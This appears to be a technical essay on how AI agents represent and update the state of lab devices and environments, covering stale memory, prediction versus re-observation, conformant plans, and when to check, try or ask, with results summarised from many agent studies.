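A person can report events that no instrument records, such as a colleague adjusting a laser. Anthropic's hardware standard lets users write down what they know about a device in ordinary language or have an agent interview them about it. But people forget to mention things, and they rarely update a description every few minutes.

A device can report its own condition if it has a suitable interface. In LADS, an OPC UA-based standard for laboratory devices, the OPC Foundation defines eight states for a lid, door or cover: opened, closed, locked, four states for a lid that is opening, closing, locking or unlocking, and an error state. These distinctions matter under the relevance test. A remote "open" command works on a closed lid but not on a locked one, which has to be unlocked first, so an agent that receives "closed" for a locked lid would choose the wrong next call.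 Manufacturers don't have to offer a remote "unlock" command, so on some devices only a person at the device can unlock the lid. The standard also allows for changes made by hand, which a harness would miss if it tracked only its own commands.

Beakers and racks have no interface, so the harness needs cameras. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LabEvolver*, built a robotic system that prepares solutions, for example by adding acid until the pH is about 5. Before it starts, the system reconstructs the initial state from color and depth images:

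1. A vision-language model identifies the objects that matter for the task.
2. The software locates each object in the images.
3. It separates the object from the background and estimates its position and orientation.
4. It compiles an entry for each object with its identity, its position and orientation, and its attributes.

The last items in the description are the robot's position and the status of its gripper. In the paper's example, the description lists the mixing beaker as empty. A balance and a pH meter measure the solution's mass and pH during the task.

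The beaker's entry gives its location and lists it as empty. The images show the location, but a little clear liquid at the bottom is hard to see. The paper doesn't make clear whether "empty" came from the images or the software entered it by default. If the software did, the default is the same kind of assumption as an agent's assumption that a lid is open. A field recording the source of the value would show which it was, and weighing the beaker would show whether it was empty, if its empty weight were known. A model applies the relevance test in the first step, so the description also omits any object the model overlooks.

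*LabEvolver*'s results don't show how much the reconstruction helped. The paper compares an ordinary agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, with its own system without the lessons from earlier runs. Both reached the target pH with all three models. The paper's system cut the time from 1,875 to 872 seconds with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 2,068 to 1,317 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but raised it from 706 to 2,311 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The two systems differ in several ways besides the initial description, and each measurement appears to come from a single run.

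### Why no list is complete

The relevance test works only for facts that somebody thinks to test. Loading a vial requires an open lid, a gripper that closes, a vial of the right size and a chamber without broken glass, among other things. Nobody can list every condition on which an action depends, which philosophers and AI researchers call the *qualification problem*.

McCarthy gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat in *Circumscription* (1980). The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. A full statement of the conditions would need "an impractical and implausible number of qualifications", and anyone could still think of another. McCarthy imagines an exasperating listener who objects that the boat might leak and, once that is ruled out, that a sea monster might swallow it.

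McCarthy replaced the list with a general rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The reasoner conjectures that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. If someone adds that the boat has a leak, the reasoner withdraws its conclusion that the boat can cross. McCarthy considered the conjecture safe in a puzzle, where by convention nothing unmentioned gets in the way. At a real river, the conjecture is only a hypothesis, and a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it.

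Agents need some rule like this, or they would never act. But if a description omits the lid, an agent following the rule will conclude that loading will work, which is the closed-lid failure. Listing the lid as "unknown" prevents this, but an obstacle can only be listed if somebody has thought of it. To cover the rest, the sample description has the entry "other problems: none reported", which lets the agent proceed. It uses "none reported" instead of "none" because the operator may not know of every problem.

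A description of the initial state can omit some obstacles because nobody thinks of them until they cause trouble. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents operate a microscope that images a surface with an extremely sharp metal tip. The agents had to restore damaged tips by pressing them into the surface or applying voltage pulses. The researchers distinguish what the instrument reports, such as its voltage, from hidden states, such as the arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip. Some hidden states are also *unmodeled*, which means the agent has not considered them. A written description can give the value of a reported state and list a hidden state the agent has considered as "unknown", but it has no entry for an unmodeled state.

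In one run, the operator deliberately bent the tip without telling the agent. The agent detected current spikes over smooth parts of the surface, where the tip should not have been touching anything. It suggested that the tip had a second point, tried all its procedures and stopped without identifying the bend. The operator then took over and couldn't get a full image of the atomic lattice either. Cheng and colleagues caution that the available observations may not have been enough to identify the cause.

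In another run, the motor that moves the tip over long distances jammed. The agent noticed a problem but guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue, so it commanded longer moves. It later recognized that its record contained the steps it had commanded, not the distance the tip had travelled. After the operator told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's voltage, 6,000 commanded steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometers. If a harness had recorded a position calculated from the commands, that entry would have been badly wrong, and the only reason to doubt it would have been its source.

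Once people knew about the jam, Cheng and colleagues mentioned it in the starting prompt of two later runs. Claude Opus 5 made four short moves of 200 to 500 steps, checked the result after each, and produced a working tip in 116 minutes. GPT-5.4-mini received the same prompt, went back to moves of up to 3,000 steps, and failed. With one run per model, the comparison is only suggestive, but the weaker model did not adapt its plan to the jam even though the prompt mentioned it.

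## What happens when the described state is wrong or out of date?

At 09:15 the heating device's lid is open, and the harness writes "lid: open" into the agent's memory. At 09:20 a technician closes the lid. At 09:30 a researcher asks the agent to heat a vial, and the agent calls `load_vial()` while the lid is closed. The agent's description of the lid is *stale*, which means it was true when the harness wrote it but no longer is.

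The description gives this agent a reason for its call, whereas an agent with no description would have had to guess. The three-call plan is correct given that entry, so a stronger model or a fuller tool definition would not necessarily prevent the mistake.

Whether a false entry is worse than no entry depends on what the agent would have done without it. Suppose an agent with no description opens the lid as a precaution in 60% of runs, and reading "lid: open" lowers this to 10%. When the lid is actually closed, the false entry lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points. An agent that never opens the lid as a precaution does no worse with the false entry, because it would have failed anyway.

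The entry will also be true some of the time. Let *f* be the share of runs in which it is false, *g* the success it adds when true and *h* the success it costs when false. Including it raises the average success rate only if

(1 − *f*) · *g* > *f* · *h*

On this device, *g* is zero for "lid: open". Calling `open_lid()` on an open lid does no harm, so a cautious agent can always call it and succeed without the entry, and a correct entry only saves a call. A false "lid: closed" is also harmless because it only leads the agent to make an unnecessary call. An entry that lets the agent skip a step therefore needs to be more reliable than one that adds a step. If the device had only a single `toggle_lid()` instead, a false entry of either kind would make loading fail.

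### A false line compared with no line

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, had agents cross a frozen lake using a partly false description stored in memory. The lake is a grid of 64 squares, some of them holes that kill the agent. The memory had one line per square, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". After writing it, they turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice. In the condition below, the changes were clustered and made about 14% of the lines false. Each percentage below comes from 250 runs.

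| Model | Deaths with stale memory | Deaths with no memory | Success with stale memory | Success with no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 28.0% | 14.4% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 30.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 1.6% | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 8.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The difference in deaths overstates how much stale memory hurt GPT-4o, because the model ran out of steps in 43% of its runs without memory and 11% with it. But stale memory also halved its success rate. With stale memory, its fatal runs lasted 8.5 steps on average, against 14.5 for its successful ones, which suggests that it walked straight into holes listed as safe.

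In every condition, the prompt also included the complete current grid, so the memory could add no new true information. The agent could therefore do without it more easily than at the heating device, where the lid's position may be hidden. Still, the experiment shows that a false line can outweigh a correct observation in the same prompt.

Sun and Zhang then had the model compare the lines with the current grid in batches of ten, and software deleted the lines the model judged out of date. GPT-4o's death rate fell to 31.6%, and its success rate rose to 32.8%. Using the correct answers to delete exactly the false lines brought no detectable further gain.

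This filter depends on how well the model reads the grid. When the grid came as a picture instead of text, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.89 and GLM-5.1 scored 0.07, where 1 means the model found every outdated line and flagged no others. At the heating device, the filter would have nothing to compare with "lid: open" unless a sensor or a person checked the lid after 09:20.

### Predicting effects or observing again

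A harness can keep a description of the state current by predicting what each action changes or by observing the state again. Prediction needs no sensor, but it accounts only for the effects of the agent's own actions, and it is reliable only if those actions work as documented. A new observation can reveal changes from any cause, such as a technician's work, but it takes extra effort and can be wrong.

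Prediction fails when a call fails and the harness updates the record anyway. Suppose the description is correct at the start, but the lid's hinge sticks:

| Call | Record afterwards | Actual state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | lid closed, vial out | lid closed, vial out |
| `open_lid()` | lid open, vial out | lid closed, vial out |
| `load_vial()` | lid open, vial in | lid closed, vial out |

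The agent chose the right calls from a correct initial state, and the harness introduced the error. The survey *Agentic Robotics* (2026) similarly warns that misjudging an action's outcome can cause a wrong state update that needs correcting later.

Updating the record only when a tool reports success would fix this example, but a tool's reply can differ from what actually happened. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, list four ways this happens. Applied to the lid, they are:

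- *Timeout after dispatch*: the lid opens, but the reply never reaches the agent.
- *Delayed visibility*: the lid opens, but a reading taken immediately afterwards still returns the old value.
- *Partial success*: the lid opens halfway, and the tool returns "done".
- *Stale conflict*: the call fails because someone changed the device after the agent last observed it.

An error therefore doesn't prove that nothing changed. If `toggle_lid()` opens the lid but the reply gets lost, an agent that tries again will close it. Mansoor and colleagues wrapped each tool in software that reads the state before any retry and classifies the intended effect as present, absent or unknown. In simulated office tasks, this reduced duplicate actions while success rates stayed similar. After a timeout, a harness could likewise list the lid as "unknown" in its own records until it has a new reading.

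Changes made by other people need different treatment. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for household robots that labels how reliable each fact is. A fact is "fresh" if the robot observed it directly and no recorded event since then could have changed it. It is "stale" if one such event has occurred, or if the robot only heard about it from someone. More such events make it "uncertain", and conflicting evidence makes it "contradicted".

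A log entry such as "technician at the bench, 09:20" would make "lid: open" stale. Without that entry, the fact would stay fresh indefinitely, because the rule counts events and ignores elapsed time. Adding times to the prompt may not be enough. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), agents with explicit time information still disagreed with people about when a new tool call was worthwhile. An agent may rely on an outdated observation, or repeat a lookup for something as stable as the Earth's radius.

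### Side effects missing from the record

Prediction can also fail when every call works. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses as its central example a robot that slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. No action violates a precondition, and no error appears. If a record begins with "board: clean" and the only listed effect of slicing is that the chicken is sliced, the record will still list the board as clean when the robot cuts the vegetables.

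Lu and colleagues call a failure *latent* if it violates no precondition and gives no feedback when it happens. It is also *irreversible* if no later action can repair it, as with the contaminated salad. Forgetting to salt a soup is latent but reversible.

Six models were given the goals of 100 cooking tasks, along with a full list of objects, initial states and actions, and were asked to write complete plans. A simulator then executed each plan while tracking hidden changes such as contamination. The share of plans with a latent failure, such as leaving an oven on or cracking unwashed eggs, ranged from 29% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 56% for GPT-5.4. No more than 17% of any model's plans were error-free.

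When GPT-5.4 acted step by step and received state updates from the simulator, failures that blocked an action fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback didn't reveal latent failures, and the extra actions created more chances for them.

The best remedy was a longer prompt that told the model to work out the current state before each step, predict the action's effects, look for hazards and revise the step if necessary, all without outside software. Latent failures per plan fell by 72% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 1.06 to 0.30, and by 69% for GPT-5.4. The share of plans with at least one latent failure fell from 29% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 56% to 17% for GPT-5.4. Both models also had more reasoning enabled in the improved runs, so the prompt may not account for all of the improvement.

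Tracking the state was not the part that reduced latent failures:

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Blocked actions per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Track the state | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Check for hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

A likely explanation is that a model told to track the state tracks what the agent is holding and which containers are open, but leaves out contamination until a prompt mentions it. A laboratory agent could make the same mistake with a used pipette tip if it records only the tip's location.

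### Observing the change and ignoring it

A new observation helps only if the agent uses it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that receives an observation that includes a knife on a table, then reasons that it still has to find a knife. The researchers collected 100 such cases from trained agents in ALFWorld and measured how the agents' beliefs changed.

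They added a yes-or-no question to the agent's log, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and compared the scores ℓ that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word:

β = [ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)] with the log − [ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)] without the log

The second bracket removes any general tendency to answer that question one way. The researchers then reversed the sign of β when the correct answer was "no", so a positive value always meant a correct belief.

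The values were close to zero before the relevant action and clearly negative once the agent had chosen the action but not yet seen the result. The observation raised them slightly, but they stayed negative. The agents had formed a wrong expectation of what the action would do and kept it after the result contradicted it, which the researchers call *belief inertia*. An agent with this problem could call `load_vial()`, receive "loading failed: lid closed", and continue with `close_lid()` as if the vial were inside.

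When Wang, Leong and colleagues added a description of the true state to the log, the beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded much more often on these cases. An agent in use has no such source of truth, so the researchers had it maintain its own written description in three steps. For the failed loading, the steps could go like this:

1. *Estimate*: the agent writes down what it expects its last action to have done. "The vial should be inside."
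2. *Verify*: it compares this with the observation. "The device reported a closed lid, so the vial is still outside."
3. *Update*: it rewrites its description. "Lid closed, vial outside."

The agent then chooses its next action from the new description. These are the success rates on tasks of kinds that were absent from training, before and after adding the three steps:

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
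|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on examples | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The large gains came from training small models to follow the steps. Prompting a much larger model to follow them helped only a little, though a version that simply reflected several times wrote more and still did worse on ALFWorld (46.3%). The method also replaces the long log with a short description, so part of the gain may come from the shorter input. In the paper's formula, the model writes its estimate after it receives the new observation, so the estimate isn't a true prediction.

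Larger models also act on outdated information. In Liang, Zhong and colleagues' *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), an agent receives a history of earlier events and then a new task. The history might show a book moving from a bed to a desk. It might also include a failed attempt to open a locked top drawer, so the agent should use the bottom one. The best of 16 models, Gemini-3-Flash, succeeded on 64.2% of tasks, averaged over four task types. Among 400 sampled failures, 61.3% began when the model acted on a memory that the history contradicted. *STT-Arena* (2026) reports similar behavior when the environment changes during a task, such as a model repeatedly trying a blocked route instead of checking what had changed.

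### Old and new values in the same memory

A memory can contain both "lid: open" from 09:15 and "lid: closed" from 09:20, and the agent then has to work out which one applies. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, built 234 long conversations about research projects, shopping and personal finance to test this. The conversations contain five kinds of task, illustrated here with constructed laboratory examples:

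| Task type | Error it tests for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Keeping a value after a later one has replaced it | A detailed plan relies on an open lid, and a brief later message reports it closed |
| Salience | Preferring a value because it comes up more often | Ten messages about one device drown out the only message about another |
| Sequence | Not recalculating a result when its input changes | Twelve vials become eighteen, but the agent still prepares two racks of six |
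| Compound | Several of these errors together | The number of vials changes in a brief message, and the number of racks depends on it |
| Anti-trap | Discarding a value that still holds | Someone changes the temperature, and the agent stops trusting the lid entry |

The researchers tested several memory systems, each with two language models answering the questions. These are the shares of 322 answers that matched the current state:

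| Source of the agent's information | Qwen-3.5-9B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the input | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 13.0% | 20.5% |
| GraphRAG | 22.4% | 17.4% |
| Mem0 | 14.9% | 17.7% |
| A-Mem | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| LightMem | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| StateMem (the researchers' system) | 23.3% | 36.3% |

Most systems did well on anti-trap tasks, where the old value is still correct, but scored close to zero on salience, sequence and compound tasks. Even with the whole conversation in its input, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the trap's intended wrong answer 64.0% of the time. The model already had all the facts, so it mostly failed at working out which value was current.

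StateMem turns each message into short entries and records which entries depend on which. When a new value replaces an old one, StateMem hides the old entry and marks everything that depended on it for rechecking. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing entries alone scored 17.4%. Marking replaced values raised the score to 29.8%, the largest single improvement. Tracking dependencies didn't improve the overall score, which was 37.3% without it.

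The low scores don't show how often memory systems fail in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the conversations as traps. They also note that StateMem's design mirrors the errors behind the traps, so its measured advantage is probably an upper bound.

A simpler method worked better when the conversation fitted in the model's input. Before answering, the model listed every relevant value in chronological order, including each revision, then applied rules such as preferring the latest value. In a smaller test of 60 scenarios, this raised the score for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Mem0 from 28.3% to 71.7%. Taking notes of the same length without the chronology or rules raised it to 56.7%.

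Similar problems appear when agents have to act. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested GPT-4.1 mini on office tasks in which a fact, such as an agreed refund, changed between sessions. The agent succeeded on 75–100% of these tasks, depending on the type of work, when its memory overwrote old values. It succeeded on 35–70% when its memory searched past records by meaning, which could return old and new values together. Combining the two gave 50–80%, worse than overwriting alone. Even when the search returned the latest value, the agent acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases.

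For the heating device, these results favor giving the agent only the latest lid entry and keeping older ones in a separate log for investigating failures. The request can still mislead the agent. *STALE* (2026) found that models often accept outdated assumptions in a question, and that they may recognize a memory as outdated but still not act on the new fact. A researcher who writes "the lid is open, so load the vial" could therefore lead the agent to ignore a correct entry that says the lid is closed. In the conversations and office tasks, someone announced every change, but the technician at the heating device told nobody about moving the lid. Neither overwriting the old entry nor keeping a chronological list would have helped until someone recorded the new position.

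### Memory inserted once at the start

Even true memories can become unhelpful as a task progresses. *MemCompiler*, the system by Ding and colleagues, stores successful past runs with explanations of why they worked. The researchers compared two ways of giving the same memories to Qwen-2.5-14B:

| Memory | ALFWorld success | ScienceWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 31.1% |
| Inserted once at the start | 35.0% | 27.9% |
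| Selected and rewritten at each step | 82.2% | 46.7% |

When the memories were inserted only once, the model's attention to them, measured inside the network, had dropped by 86.7% by step 29 in ALFWorld. A stronger model can cope better with a fixed block of memories. For example, the existing system A-Mem raised GPT-5.2's success rate on ALFWorld from 70.9% to 92.5% but lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's from 46.3% to 11.2%.

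*MemCompiler* adds a second, smaller model that runs at every step. It reads the latest observation and a "Brief State", which lists the agent's progress and its beliefs about the environment, such as where objects are. It can then advise the agent, update the Brief State, do both, or do neither. An update can add, revise or delete a belief, or condense the entries for a finished subgoal. Replacing the Brief State with the raw log of the goal and past actions lowered success on ALFWorld from 82.2% to 73.9%.

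The gain from 35.0% to 82.2% reflects training as well as timing, because the researchers trained the second model, partly by rewarding it when the agent completed a task. The stored runs show how to do a task rather than describe the present state, though like the stored procedures in the Argonne study, they can contain outdated assumptions about that state.

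## When should the agent check, try or ask?

An agent that has to load a vial but doesn't know the lid's position has four options:

| Option | At the heating device | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Read the lid sensor | It takes time, and the reading may be wrong |
| Try | Call `load_vial()` and use any error message | A failed call may do damage or go unnoticed |
| Ask | Ask the researcher whether the lid is open | It interrupts someone who may not know |
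| Cover both cases | Call `open_lid()` first, whatever the lid's position | Some devices allow no such plan |

### A plan that works from either position

*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines a *conformant plan* as a fixed sequence of actions that can be carried out and reaches the goal from every possible initial state.

A planner can look for a conformant plan by tracking the set of states the agent might be in. For the heating device, that set starts as {∅, {`lid_open`}}. Calling `open_lid()` leads to {`lid_open`} from either state, so only one possible state remains, even though the agent has observed nothing. The four-call plan (open, load, close, heat) is therefore conformant.

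The four-call plan is no longer conformant if `open_lid()` fails on an open lid. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) requires every action in a conformant plan to be possible in every state the agent might be in, and the plan's first call would fail if the lid started open. The agent could still call `close_lid()` first and then open the lid, as long as closing a closed lid is harmless. If both calls fail when the lid is already in the requested position, no conformant plan exists, because none of the four tools works in both starting states.

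This strict rule matters when an impossible call does damage or ends the run. If the device only returns the error "already open", the agent can ignore it and carry on.

*Answer Set Planning* (2022) gives a similar example in which no conformant plan exists. A security robot has to make sure a window is locked after 9 pm. The window is known to be closed, but it may or may not be locked. Flipping the lock would unlock the window if it was already locked, so the robot has to look first and flip the lock only if the window is unlocked. The device with a single `toggle_lid()` poses the same problem.

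A *contingent* or *conditional* plan includes a check and branches on the result. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) describes contingent planning as conformant planning plus a sensor model, which lists the observations possible in each state.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the lid is closed with probability p, a failed attempt costs L, and a reliable check costs c. Trying immediately has an expected loss of p × L. Checking first costs c and prevents that loss, so the agent should check when

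p × L > c

With p = 0.2 and c = 1, the answer depends on what a failed attempt does:

- If it breaks the vial and L = 50, the expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10. This is more than 1, so the agent should check.
- If it only returns an error and L = 2, the expected loss is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. This is less than 1, so the agent should try.

The agent should check when p is greater than c / L, which is 2% in the first case and 50% in the second. In a benchmark that ends the run after an impossible action, L is the value of the whole task. L is lower when the software refuses impossible calls.

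The rule assumes that all costs are in the same unit, such as minutes or dollars, that the check is always right and changes nothing, and that nobody moves the lid between the check and the call. It also assumes that the agent notices a failed attempt and has a reasonable estimate of p. An entry of "lid: open" in memory lowers that estimate, while a log entry about a technician at the bench raises it again.

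The rule also compares only two of the options. Another is to call `open_lid()` without checking, which on the original device wastes a call only if the lid was already open. If each call counts as a loss of 1, the expected waste is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, slightly less than the loss from checking. Opening the lid regardless then has the lowest expected loss when L = 50, and trying has the lowest when L = 2. Checking is most useful when the precaution uses a lot of resources or is risky.

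### What an unreliable sensor changes

A sensor can make two kinds of error. If the lid is closed but the sensor reads "open", the agent tries to load the vial and loses L. If the lid is open but the sensor reads "closed", the agent calls `open_lid()` unnecessarily, at a cost of F. When the sensor is right with probability r in both cases, following its reading is better than trying immediately if

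p · r · L − (1 − p) · (1 − r) · F > c

The first term is the loss that correct "closed" readings prevent, and the second is the loss that false ones cause. With a perfect sensor, r = 1 and the formula reduces to the original rule. For p = 0.2 and L = 50, the left-hand side has these values:

| How often the sensor is right | Opening an open lid is harmless (F = 0) | Opening an open lid costs as much as a failed loading (F = 50) |
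|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 5 |
| 80% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | −15 |

In the right-hand column, a sensor that is right 80% of the time is useless. Open lids were four times as common to begin with, so after the sensor reads "closed", the lid is equally likely to be open or closed, and the agent has no reason to prefer one call to the other.

In the left-hand column, even tossing a coin seems to help, but only because the agent then opens the lid half the time. Opening it every time would be better.

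Reading the same sensor twice helps only if its errors are independent. A stuck switch will give the same wrong reading both times, so a camera would be a better second check.

### Do models weigh the costs?

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, could make this kind of decision. In one task, a prize is in one of three boxes. The model can commit to a box or first look inside one, but each look multiplies its final reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The best policy is to commit to the most likely box if its probability of holding the prize is greater than γ, and otherwise to look inside it.

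When the prompt gave the probability for each box, the model followed the best policy in 94% of 100 problems. Without the probabilities, it did so in 23%. The best policy depends on those probabilities, so the lower score doesn't show poor reasoning. The higher score shows that even a small model can do the arithmetic when it has the probabilities, although it scored only 20% with its reasoning mode switched off.

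In a more realistic task, the agent had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test one property of the format, such as the character separating the columns, or run its code and see whether it worked. When it wasn't given probabilities for the possible formats, the agent always ran a test before its first attempt, whatever the relative penalties for testing and running code. Reinforcement learning didn't change this. When a separate program estimated the probabilities from the file's name, the agent adapted to the penalties, but the trained agent's average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

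In the formal-semantics study, agents checked the state immediately before only 7.3% of their actions. Always checking is the opposite habit, and an agent can have either habit without weighing the downsides.

Huang and colleagues measured what each habit costs. Their "aggressive" agents assume missing facts, and their "conservative" agents don't. The study used two text environments with 100 problems each:

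- In *Coin Collector*, the agent has to find its way through nine rooms to a coin. Some aggressive agents received ten statistics about the floor plans, for example that a door leads east from room 1 to room 2 in 86% of them.
- In a version of ALFWorld, the agent has to move an object between rooms in a five-room home. It received no statistics, but the contents of the rooms were realistic enough for common sense to help.

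These are the averages per problem for DeepSeek-Flash when it wrote its own plans. It solved at least 98% of the problems in every row:

| Environment | Strategy | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector | Aggressive, no statistics | 3.10 | 4.09 |
| Coin Collector | Aggressive, with statistics | 1.47 | 2.47 |
| Coin Collector | Conservative | 0.03 | 4.23 |
| ALFWorld | Aggressive | 2.83 | 3.81 |
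| ALFWorld | Conservative | 1.33 | 5.69 |

Without statistics, assuming a floor plan saved almost no model calls and caused about three extra failures per problem. With statistics, it saved 1.76 calls and caused 1.44 extra failures. Assuming was therefore better overall only if a failure was less harmful than about 1.2 extra model calls, not counting the call needed to make a new plan. The ALFWorld figures give almost the same threshold. Failures in these environments may fall below it because a rejected move changes nothing, but breaking a vial is far worse than making an extra model call.

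An agent that started aggressively and became conservative after a set number of failures did fairly well. It averaged 1.01 failed attempts and 2.71 calls in Coin Collector with statistics.

The pattern was less clear when models wrote PDDL for a classical planner to solve. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-Flash's conservative version failed slightly more often than its aggressive one and solved fewer problems (63% versus 75%).

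The models that wrote PDDL also treated the statistics almost as facts. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes still assumed a likely connection between rooms after observing that it didn't exist. The statistics were accurate because they came from the test problems themselves, and the researchers didn't test inaccurate ones. They recommend the conservative strategy where failures have serious consequences, as in laboratory protocols, but haven't tested it there.

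### Asking a person

The same rule applies to asking, with c as the burden of interrupting someone. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent compare the expected benefit of a question with the effort it demands from the user. They tested this method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with the largest gains when questions demanded a lot of effort.

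*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also accounts for the user's ability to correct the agent after it acts. If a correction takes little effort, the agent has more reason to act first, just as it does when the heating device returns a clear error message.

An agent should ask about the lid but not about the color of the casing, because the color doesn't change its plan. The benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses optimization software to calculate how much worse a plan could turn out if a fact stayed unknown. It also includes controls in which the unknown fact doesn't affect the plan.

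### Checks on real robots

In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on OpenAI's o3 a tool that returns a snapshot of the current state. Software builds the snapshot from sensor data as short facts such as `on(object, table_1)`. In the prompt, they required the agent to get a snapshot before acting and refresh it afterwards, and warned that the snapshot can become outdated when the robot moves or a person intervenes.

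Lima and colleagues' agent often checked sensibly. Before using a mobile robot to scan several locations in a simulated garden, it found that the robot was docked and had enough battery power, then undocked it. With an indoor robot, however, it sometimes put objects on a table without checking for free space. In a longer task, it relied on an old view of the table when putting down a box, which worked only because there was still plenty of room. Later, it went back to another table to confirm that nothing was left there, which wasn't strictly necessary. The paper reports individual runs rather than success rates.

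The timing of a check can matter. In one of their tasks, a robot had to carry a box containing a multimeter to a second table, and the rules prohibited placing anything on a table it hadn't looked at. The robot's camera is on its arm, so looking at the table while holding the box would have tipped the multimeter out. The agent correctly looked at the second table before fetching the box.

The agent didn't always ask when a request was ambiguous. When a user wanted "any tool I can use to screw with", it chose a screwdriver over a power drill. Its planned grasp would have hit the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop and then asked for the drill.

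If no tool reports the state, an agent may be able to build its own check. In *WetRobo* (Oikawa, Endo and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had to open an incubator door with a robot arm. It wrote a program that compared the door's current depth image with stored images of the door open and closed. The program divided the difference between the current and "open" images by the difference between the two stored images, so a fully open door would score 0 and a closed one about 1. The score fell from 1.417 to 0.179, and the agent recorded the door as open.

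The agent also tested its grip by pulling the handle 5 mm before pulling further. A small test like this combines checking and trying, because it performs part of the real action but limits the damage if the assumption is wrong. In a second laboratory, the camera didn't align the arm reliably, so the agent stopped before touching the door. These results come from one agent in two laboratories and are weak evidence of how often this approach works.

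An agent can also gather facts before it has a task. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents explore an environment without a goal and write a summary of its layout, the preconditions of actions and any failures. The harness then adds the summary to the prompt for the task. One exploration can check many facts, but some of them, such as whether a lid is open, may have changed by the time the task begins.

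### When the agent has to act to get a reading

So far, c has been the cost of a sensor reading or a question. But in many experiments, the agent has to operate equipment before there is anything to read. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory with 35 experiments of this kind. To find the concentration of an acid, for example, the agent has to add another solution with a robot arm and read a pH meter through a camera. The hidden values change from run to run, and the agent receives a goal but no procedure.

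Claude Opus 5.5, the best of seven models, succeeded on 41.4% of the 35 tasks when it controlled the arm directly. To find out what was difficult, the researchers took over parts of the work for three other models. They used five tasks for most of these tests and a larger set of 27 for the last:

| Work left to the agent | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
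| Choose a method, operate the equipment, read the instruments | 5 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Operate the equipment and read the instruments | 5 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose a method and read the instruments | 5 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Read the instruments | 5 | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Calculate the answer from readings supplied as text | 27 | 96% | 96% | 100% |

Giving the agents a method made no difference while they still had to operate the equipment, but carrying out every operation for them made a large difference. The agents therefore struggled mainly with physical control rather than with knowing what to measure. An agent might know that it should check a hidden property and still be unable to do so.

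Success fell when the researchers gave the agents a written method as well as carrying out the operations. The agents followed the steps without adapting, for instance reading a pointer before the tray had stopped moving. A check can give the wrong answer just because the agent makes it too early.

### Does the agent notice a failed attempt?

Trying first makes sense only if the agent notices failures and can recover from them. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 simulated robot-arm tasks. Each contains a hidden obstacle that defeats the usual approach, such as a key that turns only counterclockwise. The agent can repair its mistakes as it goes, but it learns whether it has succeeded only after it declares the attempt finished or runs out of budget. It then has up to two more attempts, usually after the scene resets.

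| Model | Success without any error | Success on first attempt, including repairs | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.7% | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.0% | 47.5% | 82.5% |
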